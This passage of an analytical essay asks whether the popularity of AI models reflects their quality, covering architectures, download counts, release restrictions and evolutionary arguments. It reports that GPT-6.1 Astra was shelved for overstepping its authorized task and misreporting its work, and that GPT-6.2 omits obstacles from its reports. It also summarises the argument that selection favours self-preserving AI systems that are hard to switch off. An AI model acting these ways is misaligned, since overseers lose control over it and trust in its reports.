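Haohai Sun, who led the model's initial training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* On the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, small hybrids had looked as good as models with full attention. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex, multi-step reasoning. The team devised new measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But the team had not tested whether those measures would still predict real performance in even larger models.

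Sun's other reasons had to do with engineering:

- Linear attention was much more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and the team had run into serious precision problems while training M1.
- Many linear designs spend so much time moving data that the GPU's arithmetic units sit idle, even during training.
- Software for linear attention still needed good ways to reuse earlier computation when a conversation continues, and to speed up writing by drafting several tokens ahead.

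In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the input reaches a few thousand tokens, but these problems kept MiniMax from getting the full benefit. Sun thought all of the problems could be solved.

The company also tried sliding windows, and performance dropped noticeably as inputs grew longer. However, the team had converted a model that already used full attention. Sun attributed the drop to important attention patterns that form early in training and are hard to change later. The trial is therefore weak evidence about models that use sliding windows from the start.

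The weakness in reasoning favors full attention on any chip, although Sun gave no scores for it. The engineering problems mainly reflect how much work people had put into each design. Both influenced MiniMax's decision to return to full attention, so someone who knew only the decision could not tell how much each had mattered.

Many people online nonetheless decided within days that efficient attention was dead, according to *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a post by a developer of hybrid models. MiniMax had not claimed this. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention. The finished model has 57 layers with sparse attention and only three with full attention.

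### What open models now use

Tan and colleagues surveyed the attention designs of open and other publicly documented models up to September 22, 2026. They grouped models that were released together with the same design, and could classify 58 of the resulting 59 records:

| Period | Records | One main mechanism | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 9 (36%) |
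| 2026, to September 22 | 27 | 10 | 17 (63%) |

They conclude that designs are diversifying rather than converging. Hybrids have become the majority, but the category includes even models that only mix local with global attention. Researchers at Alibaba, whose own Qwen models are among the hybrids, selected the sample. Successive releases from one developer count separately, so the 17 hybrids of 2026 do not represent 17 independent decisions.

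The survey also lists the designs of 11 high-scoring open models. Only one, K2-Horizon, uses full attention in every layer. Five others use sparse, local or compressed attention, some alongside full attention, and the remaining five combine attention with recurrent layers. The feedback between chips and algorithms has evidently not locked developers into full attention. Longer inputs have made its computing demands a bigger problem, and some of the alternatives now run well enough on existing chips.

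All 11 models keep some way to look up individual earlier tokens. That agreement is better evidence of merit than the earlier dominance of full attention, because many of the models' developers replaced most of their full-attention layers and still kept a way to retrieve tokens. It also fits the controlled tests, in which purely linear models did worse at retrieval. But high scores in the survey are not evidence for any particular mechanism, since the models also differ in size, data and training.

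The five models with recurrent layers are more alike than "diversifying" suggests. Three are Qwen models. The other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, come from different companies but use the same recurrent layer, KDA (Kimi Delta Attention). All five have about three recurrent layers for every attention layer (GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 recurrent and 11 attention layers). This ratio may be close to the best one, or it may be a convention that one developer started and others copied, like the 300 billion training tokens of earlier models.

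## Downloads of open models compared with their measured quality

Only a few dozen companies choose the architecture of a major language model, but millions of people choose which finished models to download. Hugging Face publishes a download count for every open model it hosts, and researchers can test those models on the same questions. Comparing downloads with the results is therefore a more direct test of whether popular options are better.

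### How concentrated downloads are

A very small share of models receives most of the downloads, but published figures differ on how small. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads. That would be about 30 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face.

Other counts rule out the claim that 0.0015% of models have 95% of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reported that its top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, had 49.6% of all downloads. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that even among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, the top 100 had only 53.4% of downloads. The intended figure may be 0.15%, with the proportion 0.0015 mistakenly printed as a percentage. About 3,000 models would then have 95% of downloads, which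 fits the other counts much better. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reported that 1.5% of models had 99.2% of downloads.

### What a download counts

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts as a download every request for certain files, by default a settings file called config.json. This includes requests for information about the file that don't fetch the file itself. A program that only checks whether a model has changed could therefore add to the count without any person being involved.

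Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that its download figures include repeated downloads by the same user. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the site counts everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download for datasets, but Hugging Face describes no such rule for models. A company that automatically tests its software with a model a thousand times a day could add a thousand downloads daily, while a company that downloads the model once and serves it to a million customers could add only one.

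Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 137 million parameters, was the most downloaded text-generation model in the 30 days to September 30, 2025, with 11.6 million downloads. Meta's similarly small OPT-125m came second, with 8.1 million downloads but only 218 likes from users. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far more capable model, had 7.2 million downloads and 4,689 likes. Few people would choose GPT-2 for the quality of its answers, but a small, familiar model is convenient for testing software.

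Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, agree that automated systems inflate the counts, particularly for small models, but they find that downloads correlate strongly with other available usage data. The broad trends match, with Chinese open models overtaking American ones in mid-2025 both in downloads and in use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

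Downloads match use less closely for individual developers. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million of the roughly 2 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads, yet none was among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter in January 2026. Downloads seem good enough to show large shifts in use, but not to rank similar models.

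### The search for hidden gems

Kahana and colleagues set out two explanations for the concentration of downloads. Under the *efficient discovery* hypothesis, users find the best models. Under the *information asymmetry* hypothesis, better models exist but users lack the information to find them, so they settle for well-known ones.

To decide between the two, the researchers tested fine-tuned versions of four base models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Models in the same family are about the same size and cost the same to run, so choosing a better one doesn't raise a user's running costs. For each family, the researchers selected up to 400 complete fine-tunes and 400 *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that modify the base model. Each group included the 300 most popular models and 100 chosen at random. Many would not run, which left 2,026 models.

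The researchers gave each model 2,500 questions from *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024), a collection built from existing public benchmarks. They used 500 questions for each of five tasks, including grade-school mathematics and Python programming.

They defined a *hidden gem* as a model that meets three conditions:

- It is not among the 1% of models with the most downloads.
- It is among the 1% with the best performance on the task.
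- It performs better than every model in the most downloaded 1%.

They found a gem in every family, both for each of the five tasks and for all five combined. The table compares the best popular model with the gem, in percent of questions answered correctly:

| Family | Mathematics | Programming | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.5 → 89.0 | 68.6 → 73.3 | 71.6 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 → 92.1 | 80.9 → 82.1 | 78.3 → 79.1 |
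| Mistral-7B | 40.6 → 80.7 | 47.0 → 58.8 | 55.6 → 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 → 96.0 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 71.3 → 74.7 |

The results show that users don't always find the very best model, and Kahana and colleagues conclude that this refutes efficient discovery. But always finding the best model is a demanding standard, because users who choose well would still fail it if they missed one better model among hundreds.

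The evidence for information asymmetry is weaker. Of the 24 gems, 19 had no documentation of their performance and three had only results for unrelated tasks, so 92% lacked relevant documentation. However, poor documentation is common throughout Hugging Face. To show that it keeps good models from becoming popular, one would have to compare the gems with equally good models that are popular.

The most striking gem, the Llama model that scored 96.0% in mathematics, is an official NVIDIA release. Unlike the other gems, it has documentation that reports results on the same mathematics benchmark, so users could have found it by searching. Many of them may have preferred the ordinary Llama model because they needed more than mathematics.

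### Official models against a random choice

The same study contains good evidence that choosing a popular model works better than choosing at random. Official releases get most of the downloads, and in the Qwen2.5-3B family two of them account for over 80%. Kahana and colleagues ranked all the models in each family by their combined performance on the five tasks, then compared the best official model with a random pick. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the best official model's accuracy gain over a random pick as a share of the gain from choosing the best model in the family.

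| Family | Models tested | Mean rank, random pick | Mean rank, best official model | Accuracy: random / official / best | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 233.8 | 56.5 | 58.8 / 71.6 / 73.2 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 318.4 | 30.0 | 59.9 / 78.3 / 79.1 | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 144.6 | 62.0 | 43.1 / 55.6 / 69.6 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 270.8 | 41.0 | 60.1 / 71.3 / 74.7 | 77% |

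In three of the four families, a user who took the best official model got most of the available benefit. The official Llama model ranked 41st, but it was 11.2 points better than a random pick and 3.4 points worse than the best. Popularity was a good guide to which models were well above average but a poor one for finding the best. The same was largely true of download counts in the Music Lab experiment.

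Mistral-7B is the exception. It is the oldest of the four base models, so people who fine-tuned it later may have had better data and methods than its developer did. If so, its popularity reflects how it compared with the alternatives in 2023, and users kept downloading it after better versions had appeared.

These results compare official models with everything else, so they do not show that downloads predict quality among the unofficial ones. The random picks also came from a pool made up mostly of each family's more popular models, so a random pick from all uploads might do worse.

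Popularity can also be more useful than a small test for choosing a model. In the study's simulations, a user who gave every Llama model ten questions and picked the top scorer ended up with a model whose mean rank was 222, while the official model ranked 41st. Even with 100 questions per model, the mean rank was 86, because with so many candidates a mediocre model will often get the top score by chance. In the Mistral family, however, ten questions per model were enough to beat the official release.

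Kahana and colleagues developed a more efficient search. It gives all the models the same few questions, keeps only the best 100 after that first round, and then tests these on more questions in each round while eliminating the weakest. With an average of 50 questions per model, it found Llama models with a mean rank of 3. This still requires running over 600 models and scoring about 31,000 answers. A company that will use a model millions of times might find this worthwhile, but most individuals would be better off with the official release.

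### Comparisons between families

The hidden-gems study compares models only within a family, but most users must first choose between families. Lambert and Brand provide some evidence on this choice. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads about seven months later. Lambert and Brand reason that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, because users tend to choose the best model.

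The order of events fits that explanation better than the details do. DeepSeek V3 put Chinese models ahead in Arena, but most of the growth in downloads came from Qwen. Qwen offers models in many sizes, including very small ones, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Users may have chosen Qwen because it had the best model that would run on their computers. A ranking of each country's best model does not measure that kind of merit.

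### How large the gains really are

The gains in the hidden-gems study are probably too high, because the researchers looked for the highest scores among hundreds. Some models score well partly by luck, and the winner is likely to be one of them. Suppose that fifty fine-tunes were exactly as good at mathematics as the official Qwen2.5-3B model, with a true accuracy of 83.5%. On 500 questions, the standard deviation of each score would be

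√(0.835 × 0.165 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

The highest of fifty independent scores would on average be 2.25 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or about 3.7 points. The gem in that family scored 5.5 points above the official model, so luck could account for a large part of its lead. The effect of luck is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, because related models answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones right.

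The same calculation for all 2,500 questions together gives about 2 points. Chance could therefore explain the overall gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points in the two Qwen families, but not the gains of 3.4 points for Llama and 14.0 for Mistral. Retesting the winners on new questions would remove this bias.

The choice of questions may also favor some fine-tunes. RouterBench consists mainly of well-known public benchmarks, so developers could have trained their models on the same questions. The risk seems greatest for GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark with 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems (*TensorOpera Router*, 2024). *LLMRank* (2025) describes GSM8K as one of three benchmarks that dominate RouterBench, but the test problems alone would make up less than 4% of the 34,623 prompts it analyzes. RouterBench therefore probably also includes some of the training problems.

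If so, the test could be unfair even when no developer has cheated. People who fine-tune a model for mathematics commonly use published training problems, and the model may memorize some of the answers. The official models may also have been trained on these problems, but a specialized fine-tune has probably been trained on them more. The largest gains on any single task, 40.1 points for Mistral and 12.8 for Llama, were both in mathematics.

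The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens in mathematics and programming and to 50 in the other tasks. A model that reasons at length could reach the limit before giving its answer. Some fine-tunes may have gained points because their answers were brief, an advantage that would not help a user who allows longer answers.

### Other reasons to choose a popular model

Users need more from a model than high test scores. Sayed and Schuldt recommend checking a model's size and license first, because a company can't use a model that its computers can't run or whose license forbids commercial use. They then suggest checking whether the model supports the right languages, works with common software, and receives updates. Official releases often have an advantage in software support and updates, so a company could reasonably prefer one to an unknown person's fine-tune that scores 1.6 points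 higher.

The benefits of support also grow with a model's popularity, as they do for the optimizer AdamW. Downloads may therefore be better evidence of how easy a model is to use than of how well it answers questions. But convenience is a less convincing explanation for the popularity of Mistral's official model, which got 40.6% of the mathematics questions right, while an unpopular fine-tune got 80.7%. Even if memorized problems inflated that gain, someone who needed a model for mathematics would probably have been better off with the fine-tune.

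### Documentation and popularity

Users who cannot test hundreds of models may judge them by their documentation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Learning From the Best*, using 66,909 models from Hugging Face. They measured 31 features of each model's page and files, then compared the most popular 10% of models with the least popular 80%, once by downloads in the previous 30 days and once by likes.

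The two groups differed most consistently in their documentation. The median description was 451 words for the most downloaded models and 234 for the least downloaded. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and software. These differences were modest, and the groups overlapped a lot. If one picked a model at random from each group, the more popular one would have the longer description about 65% of the time.

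The features were more informative together. A statistical model that used 26 of them ranked a random popular model above a random unpopular one 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. Description length contributed the most to both predictions. Downloads and likes had a correlation of only 0.36, so a model can do well on one without doing well on the other.

It is tempting to conclude that better documentation would make hidden gems popular, but at least four explanations fit the data:

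- Good documentation attracts users.
- Developers who build better models also write better documentation.
- Well-known companies attract users by reputation and can afford to write more.
- Developers improve the documentation after a model becomes popular, because more people ask questions about it.

Wu and colleagues state that their study is observational and does not establish causes. None of their 31 features measures how well a model performs, so the data cannot separate the first two explanations. They also did not fully account for developers' reputations. Whether a model's structured metadata included any performance results made a negligible difference to its popularity. This is some evidence against the idea that users are mainly looking for test scores, although many developers put their scores in the text instead.

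The sample also leaves out most of the models that might be hidden gems. Wu and colleagues excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed their earlier filters. Even their "unpopular" models had therefore attracted some attention. To check whether automated downloads had distorted the results, they removed the 1% of models with the most downloads, and their main findings hardly changed. This check rules out a few extreme cases as the cause, but not automated downloads spread across thousands of models.

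Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they test a large number of obscure models, write good documentation for a random half, and record downloads over the following months. Downloads should rise for good and bad models alike if documentation alone attracts users, but mainly for the models that did well in the tests if users lack only reliable information about quality.

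## How developers' release decisions shape which systems are common

People who download open models from Hugging Face choose from much the same list, but most of the best-known AI systems are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private and sell access. A closed system's developer decides whether to release it, to whom, at what price, and whether people get it automatically. Developers make these decisions before any user can judge the system, and the decisions can affect how common it becomes far more than its quality does.

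### Availability, defaults and choice

A simple model separates the developer's decisions from the users'. Suppose there are two systems, A and B, and let

- a be the share of all users who are able to use B
- d be the share of those users who stay with the *default*, the option they get without choosing
- p be the share of the remaining users who choose B.

If A is the default, then

B's share = a × (1 − d) × p

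If B is the default, its share is a × (d + (1 − d) × p). Only p measures what users think when they compare the two. In practice, though, d also depends a little on quality, because people abandon a default that annoys them.

Suppose that B is clearly the better liked, so that 73% of people who make a choice prefer it:

| Who can use B | Default | B's share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None | 73% |
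| Everyone | A, and 80% stay with it | 15% |
| Everyone | B, and 80% stay with it | 95% |
| 1% of users | None | 0.7% |
| 1% of users | A, and 80% stay with it | 0.15% |

An observer who knows a and d can calculate p from B's share, but small errors can change the result a great deal. If B's share is 14.6% and 80% of users stay with the default, then 73% of choosers prefer B. If only 70% stay, the same share means that 49% prefer B and slightly more than half prefer A.

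Withholding one system also raises the shares of the others. In a standard model of choice, each option has a value v and a share proportional to eᵛ. If only A and B are available and B is worth one unit more than A, B's share is e/(e + 1), or 73%. If a third system, C, is as good as B, B's share falls to e/(2e + 1), or 42%. If C's developer then cancels it, B gains 31 points without having improved.

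B still has 2.7 times as many users as A in both cases, so the ratio between two systems that the same people can choose is more informative than either one's share. But that ratio stays constant only if C takes users from A and B in proportion to how many each has. If C closely resembled B, it would take users mostly from B.

### Models restricted because of their abilities

Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when the company announced it in April 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that would use it to find and fix security flaws in software. Anthropic claimed the model was so good at this work that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026).

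*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and several others as members of the group given access to the model, along with more than 40 further organizations. Anthropic later added about 150 more, for a total of roughly 200. Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old, but Opus 4.6 would have had far more users. Anthropic restricted access because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, so a count of users is biased against the more capable model. Anthropic also paid for members' access, so even heavy use within the group is weak evidence of what they would have bought.

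Two of Anthropic's later products, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas so that Anthropic can release it more widely, while only vetted organizations can use Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap the company attributes to Fable's safeguards. The two products have the same merit for work that the safeguards do not affect, so a difference in how common they are would mainly reflect the rules on access.

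### GPT-6 Astra's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on September 3 that a limited set of organizations would get it first, followed in the coming days by paying ChatGPT customers and developers who build on OpenAI's models. 9to5Mac reported that access for companies was off by default until an administrator turned it on.

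Early counts would therefore have understated how many people wanted Astra. Later counts are also hard to interpret, because employees cannot choose Astra if their company's administrator has left it off. One administrator's decision can add or remove thousands of users at once, so those users are evidence of only one judgment.

OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI warned other users that safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some tasks with no obvious connection to security.

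OpenAI's published security scores for Astra came from the version with special access, so Astra's test results and user counts are for different products. A security team that tried the public version and went back to an older model may have been rejecting the safeguards rather than the underlying model.

The same problem grew with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the new model ran its own code through recently disclosed browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded to such results by tightening the default restrictions, and it acknowledges that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. If security researchers now use it less, they have good reason to, but it would be wrong to infer that the underlying model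 had become worse at security, because it had improved.

### Shelved, suspended and retired models

The public could not use GPT-6.1 Astra either, but for a different reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorized task or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

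GPT-6.1 Astra's absence from the open market is evidence about its merit only for some goals. It suggests that the model was a poor choice for anyone who needed it to respect limits, but not that it was bad at coding or research. Mythos Preview was also absent from the open market, and its absence suggested unusual ability.

Outsiders can tell these cases apart only because the companies and the press explained them. When a developer drops a model without saying why, outsiders cannot know whether it failed a safety test, cost too much to run or was no better than its predecessor.

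A model's release is also weaker evidence of its safety than GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation might suggest. According to Infobae, the safety document for GPT-6.2 shows that the model is more likely to leave out obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier partly because of a similar fault. OpenAI said it was investigating the omissions but released GPT-6.2 anyway.

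Governments can also make a model unavailable. According to Anthropic's page on its Mythos models, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and the company later restored access for a set of US organizations after export controls were lifted and the government approved. A fall in use during such a period does not reflect users' opinions of the model. If a model normally has 10% of a market and is unavailable for four weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, its average share for the quarter is 6.9%. The effect may outlast the suspension, because some customers will stay with whatever they used in the meantime. If only American customers regain access, comparisons between countries are also misleading.

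Retiring a model biases the count in a similar way. According to 9to5Mac, when GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, it replaced GPT-4o and several other models as ChatGPT's default. Apple then switched the ChatGPT requests that pass through its own software, including those from Siri, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. OpenAI and Apple made these changes for users, but usage data would make it look as if many users had left GPT-4o for a better rival almost overnight. Such a sudden change suggests that a company made the decision, since people who switch by choice usually do so gradually.

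### Bundles and prices

A developer can also limit a newer and better model to a smaller audience. OpenAI gave GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October 2026. In November, it released GPT-6.2, the successor for everyday conversation, only to paying customers and gave no date for anyone else, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 did better than GPT-6, by 24.3 points in understanding images. Most ChatGPT users could not choose GPT-6.2 without paying, so GPT-6's larger audience is not evidence that people prefer GPT-6.

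Bundling a model with other products can make it more common regardless of its merit. Geekweek reports that the two professional versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are available in Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, AI assistants for office work and programming. A company may buy one of these assistants because it works with the software its staff already use. Its employees then add to the number of people using OpenAI's models, even if nobody at the company compared those models with a rival's.

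Price affects which of the two versions people use. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sol at $2 and $10. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 16 cents with Astra and 4 cents with Sol. Sol could easily receive more requests than Astra even if Astra always gave the better answer, because for many questions a better answer is not worth another 12 cents.

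How common a model appears also depends on the unit used to count its use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If a model needs half as many tokens for the same work, its share of tokens falls even though its users are better off.

### Closed and open models on OpenRouter

In 2025, many customers chose closed models even when cheaper open ones scored higher on standard tests. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using OpenRouter's data from May to September. Customers can switch models more easily on OpenRouter than in most of the market because they reach all the models through one interface.

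| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| Share of revenue | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Average price (closed = 100) | 100 | 15.7 |
| Average score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (closed = 100) | 100 | 89.6 |

The averages for price and score give more weight to models with more use.

The open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on GPQA and by 52% to 46% on a programming test, at about a tenth of the price. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue also estimated that an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with the same price and test scores. That estimate is uncertain, because it lost statistical significance when they allowed the effect of test scores on use to differ between open and closed models.

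Nagle and Yue then simulated moving all use of a closed model to an open one whenever the open one was both cheaper and higher-scoring. In the simulation, average prices fell by about 71% and average test performance rose by about 14%. If OpenRouter, which has about 1% of the market or less, is typical of the rest, switching would have saved customers an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025. They treat this figure as the value that customers implicitly place on everything other than price and test scores, and do not conclude that customers were irrational.

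Companies may prefer closed models partly because they trust the suppliers. An established company offers legal recourse if something goes wrong, and a manager is unlikely to lose a job for choosing a famous supplier. Some distrust of open models rests on mistakes, such as the belief that foreign agents can intercept questions to a foreign-trained model even when a company runs it on its own computers. Integration may also discourage switching, because companies adapt their instructions and software to the quirks of one model, so a replacement with higher scores may work worse at first. Nagle and Yue could not measure how much each factor contributed.

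Closed models may also be better in ways that the tests miss. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive gains of leading closed models do not show up on public benchmarks. Small differences in accuracy can matter a lot in long tasks. If a single error ruins a fifty-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes 36%.

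Even a modest advantage in reliability can justify a closed model's higher price. Nagle and Yue put the average price in summer 2025 at $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. On a job that takes a million tokens, the open model saves $1.63. If each failure costs $50 of an engineer's time, the closed model is cheaper overall once its failure rate is 3.3 percentage points lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models gave the best value at low and middle prices on GPQA, but that closed models made up most of the group with the fewest errors. This is consistent with customers paying for reliability.

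That explanation fits the most expensive models better than it fits GPT-4.1, which cost more and scored lower than Qwen. Customers may have been slow to leave a familiar model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that switching to better and cheaper closed models would have captured some of the same savings. They therefore partly measured a reluctance to leave old models, which has little to do with whether a model is open.

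Later data also suggest that customers were slow to switch. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open models had reached 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2026, counting only models identified by name in the data. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, but a difference in counting probably does not explain such a large change. Customers may have taken time to notice good open models, or the models may have improved in ways that mattered to them. New customers with different needs may also have joined. At the 2025 price ratio, 69.1% of tokens would bring in only about 26% of revenue.

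None of these figures describe AI users in general. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, which then served over 5 million developers and offered more than 300 models. Nagle and Yue give good reasons to doubt OpenRouter's claim that this is a representative cross-section. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more willing than others to try open models. The data also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under their own contracts, and people who run open models on their own computers. Tunguz, who is enthusiastic about the growth of open models, notes that they still account for a fraction of all AI use.

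### Recovering evidence of merit

The most direct remedy is to compare systems only among people who could have chosen either one, on known terms. Arena's anonymous votes also remove the effects of price, brand and default options. Nagle and Yue report that open models' ratings there averaged 97.25% of closed models'. If a closed model were rated 1,450, an open model at that percentage would be rated about 40 points lower, and on the usual scale for such ratings voters would prefer its answer about 44% of the time. Open models had only 21% of OpenRouter's tokens in the same year, so much of the gap in use was probably due to something other than how good their answers looked. However, Arena voters mostly judge single answers, so they would not notice if a model failed halfway through a long job.

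A change of default can reveal preferences that are hard to infer from market share while the default stays the same. Suppose a company switches its default from A to B but keeps both available, and B's share rises from 14.6% to 94.6%. In the simple model, the 80-point increase comes entirely from users who keep whichever system is the default. The other 20% choose for themselves. B's original 14.6% share came from this group, so 73% of them prefer B. This estimate is valid only if people are equally passive about both systems and nothing else changes at the same time. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o instead of leaving it available beside GPT-5, it removed the comparison that would have shown how many people preferred each.

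Price changes are useful for the same reason, but comparing the prices of different models is not. *State of AI* found that a model with a 10% lower price had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Better models usually cost more, which hides the effect of price, so the finding does not show how customers would respond if one model became cheaper. OpenAI's November release allows a rough version of a better test, because the company cut Astra's price by 20% when it introduced GPT-6.2 but kept Sol's the same. More use of Astra could come from the lower price or the better model, so more use of Sol would be stronger evidence that customers valued the improvement.

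A developer could learn more by giving a new model to a random half of its customers. Developers seldom do this in staged releases. They usually start with partners, vetted organizations or people on expensive plans, who differ from other customers.

Where access is limited, an observer can still measure what share of people keep using a system after trying it. Suppose 1,000 people try system A and 300 still use it a month later, while only 50 people can try system B and 30 still use it a month later. A has ten times as many users, but 60% of the people who tried B kept using it, compared with 30% for A. With only 50 people, B's figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the 30-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still reflect who got access, since developers tend to offer restricted systems first to people with a strong need for them.

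Tunguz's data contain weak evidence of such retention. Use of open models surged as developers tested each new group of releases, then settled at a higher level than before. If developers had only been curious, use should have fallen back to its earlier level. But the totals do not show whether the same customers stayed, and the leading open models kept changing. Records of individual customers would settle the question, especially records from the first weeks after a trial, before a company has built so much around a model that switching becomes expensive.

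## Evolutionary models of AI populations

When a developer drops one model and builds the next one on another, it decides which designs later models will inherit. Some writers therefore treat AI systems as an evolving population in which the common traits are the fit ones. They use *fitness* to mean how widely a system is adopted, not how good it is, so a fit system can still be a bad one. One prominent version of the theory predicts that the fittest systems will be harmful.

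### Lewontin's conditions and selfish systems

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin described natural selection in a form that does not depend on genes, or even on living things. It occurs in any population that meets three conditions:

- Individuals vary.
- Descendants resemble the individuals they come from (heredity).
- Some kinds of individual leave more descendants than others (differential success).

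The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different systems, base new versions on earlier ones, and copy the ones that succeed. He concluded that competition would favor selfish systems, meaning those whose behavior helps them spread at others' expense, with or without intent.

Suppose one company's system never breaks the law, while a rival's breaks it whenever the expected fine is smaller than the profit. The rival has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. In nature, altruism evolves mostly between relatives or between individuals who can return favors. Hendrycks doesn't expect either kind of altruism to protect people from machines that are not their kin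 and no longer need their help.

If he is right, the prevalence of a trait among AI systems could be a reason to distrust it. But Lewontin's conditions imply only that the makeup of the population will change. Which traits spread depends on what makes a system successful, so the conditions do not establish that selfish ones will.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but the traits that spread depend on the breeder's aims. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced them.

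A population is domesticated, in this sense, if humans control its reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, so Boudry and Friederich think dogs are a better comparison for AI systems than wild animals are. If developers weed out systems that deceive people or resist control, those traits reduce a system's fitness. Market competition doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete hard, but flying became much safer because passengers cared about safety, regulators insisted on it, and a bad accident could ruin an airline.

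If AI development resembles animal breeding, a common trait is evidence of what the people selecting the systems wanted. That counts as merit only for someone who shares their aims. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could select the most lethal systems.

The reply fails if humans lose control of AI reproduction. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power could evolve much as Hendrycks fears. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend absolute, centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

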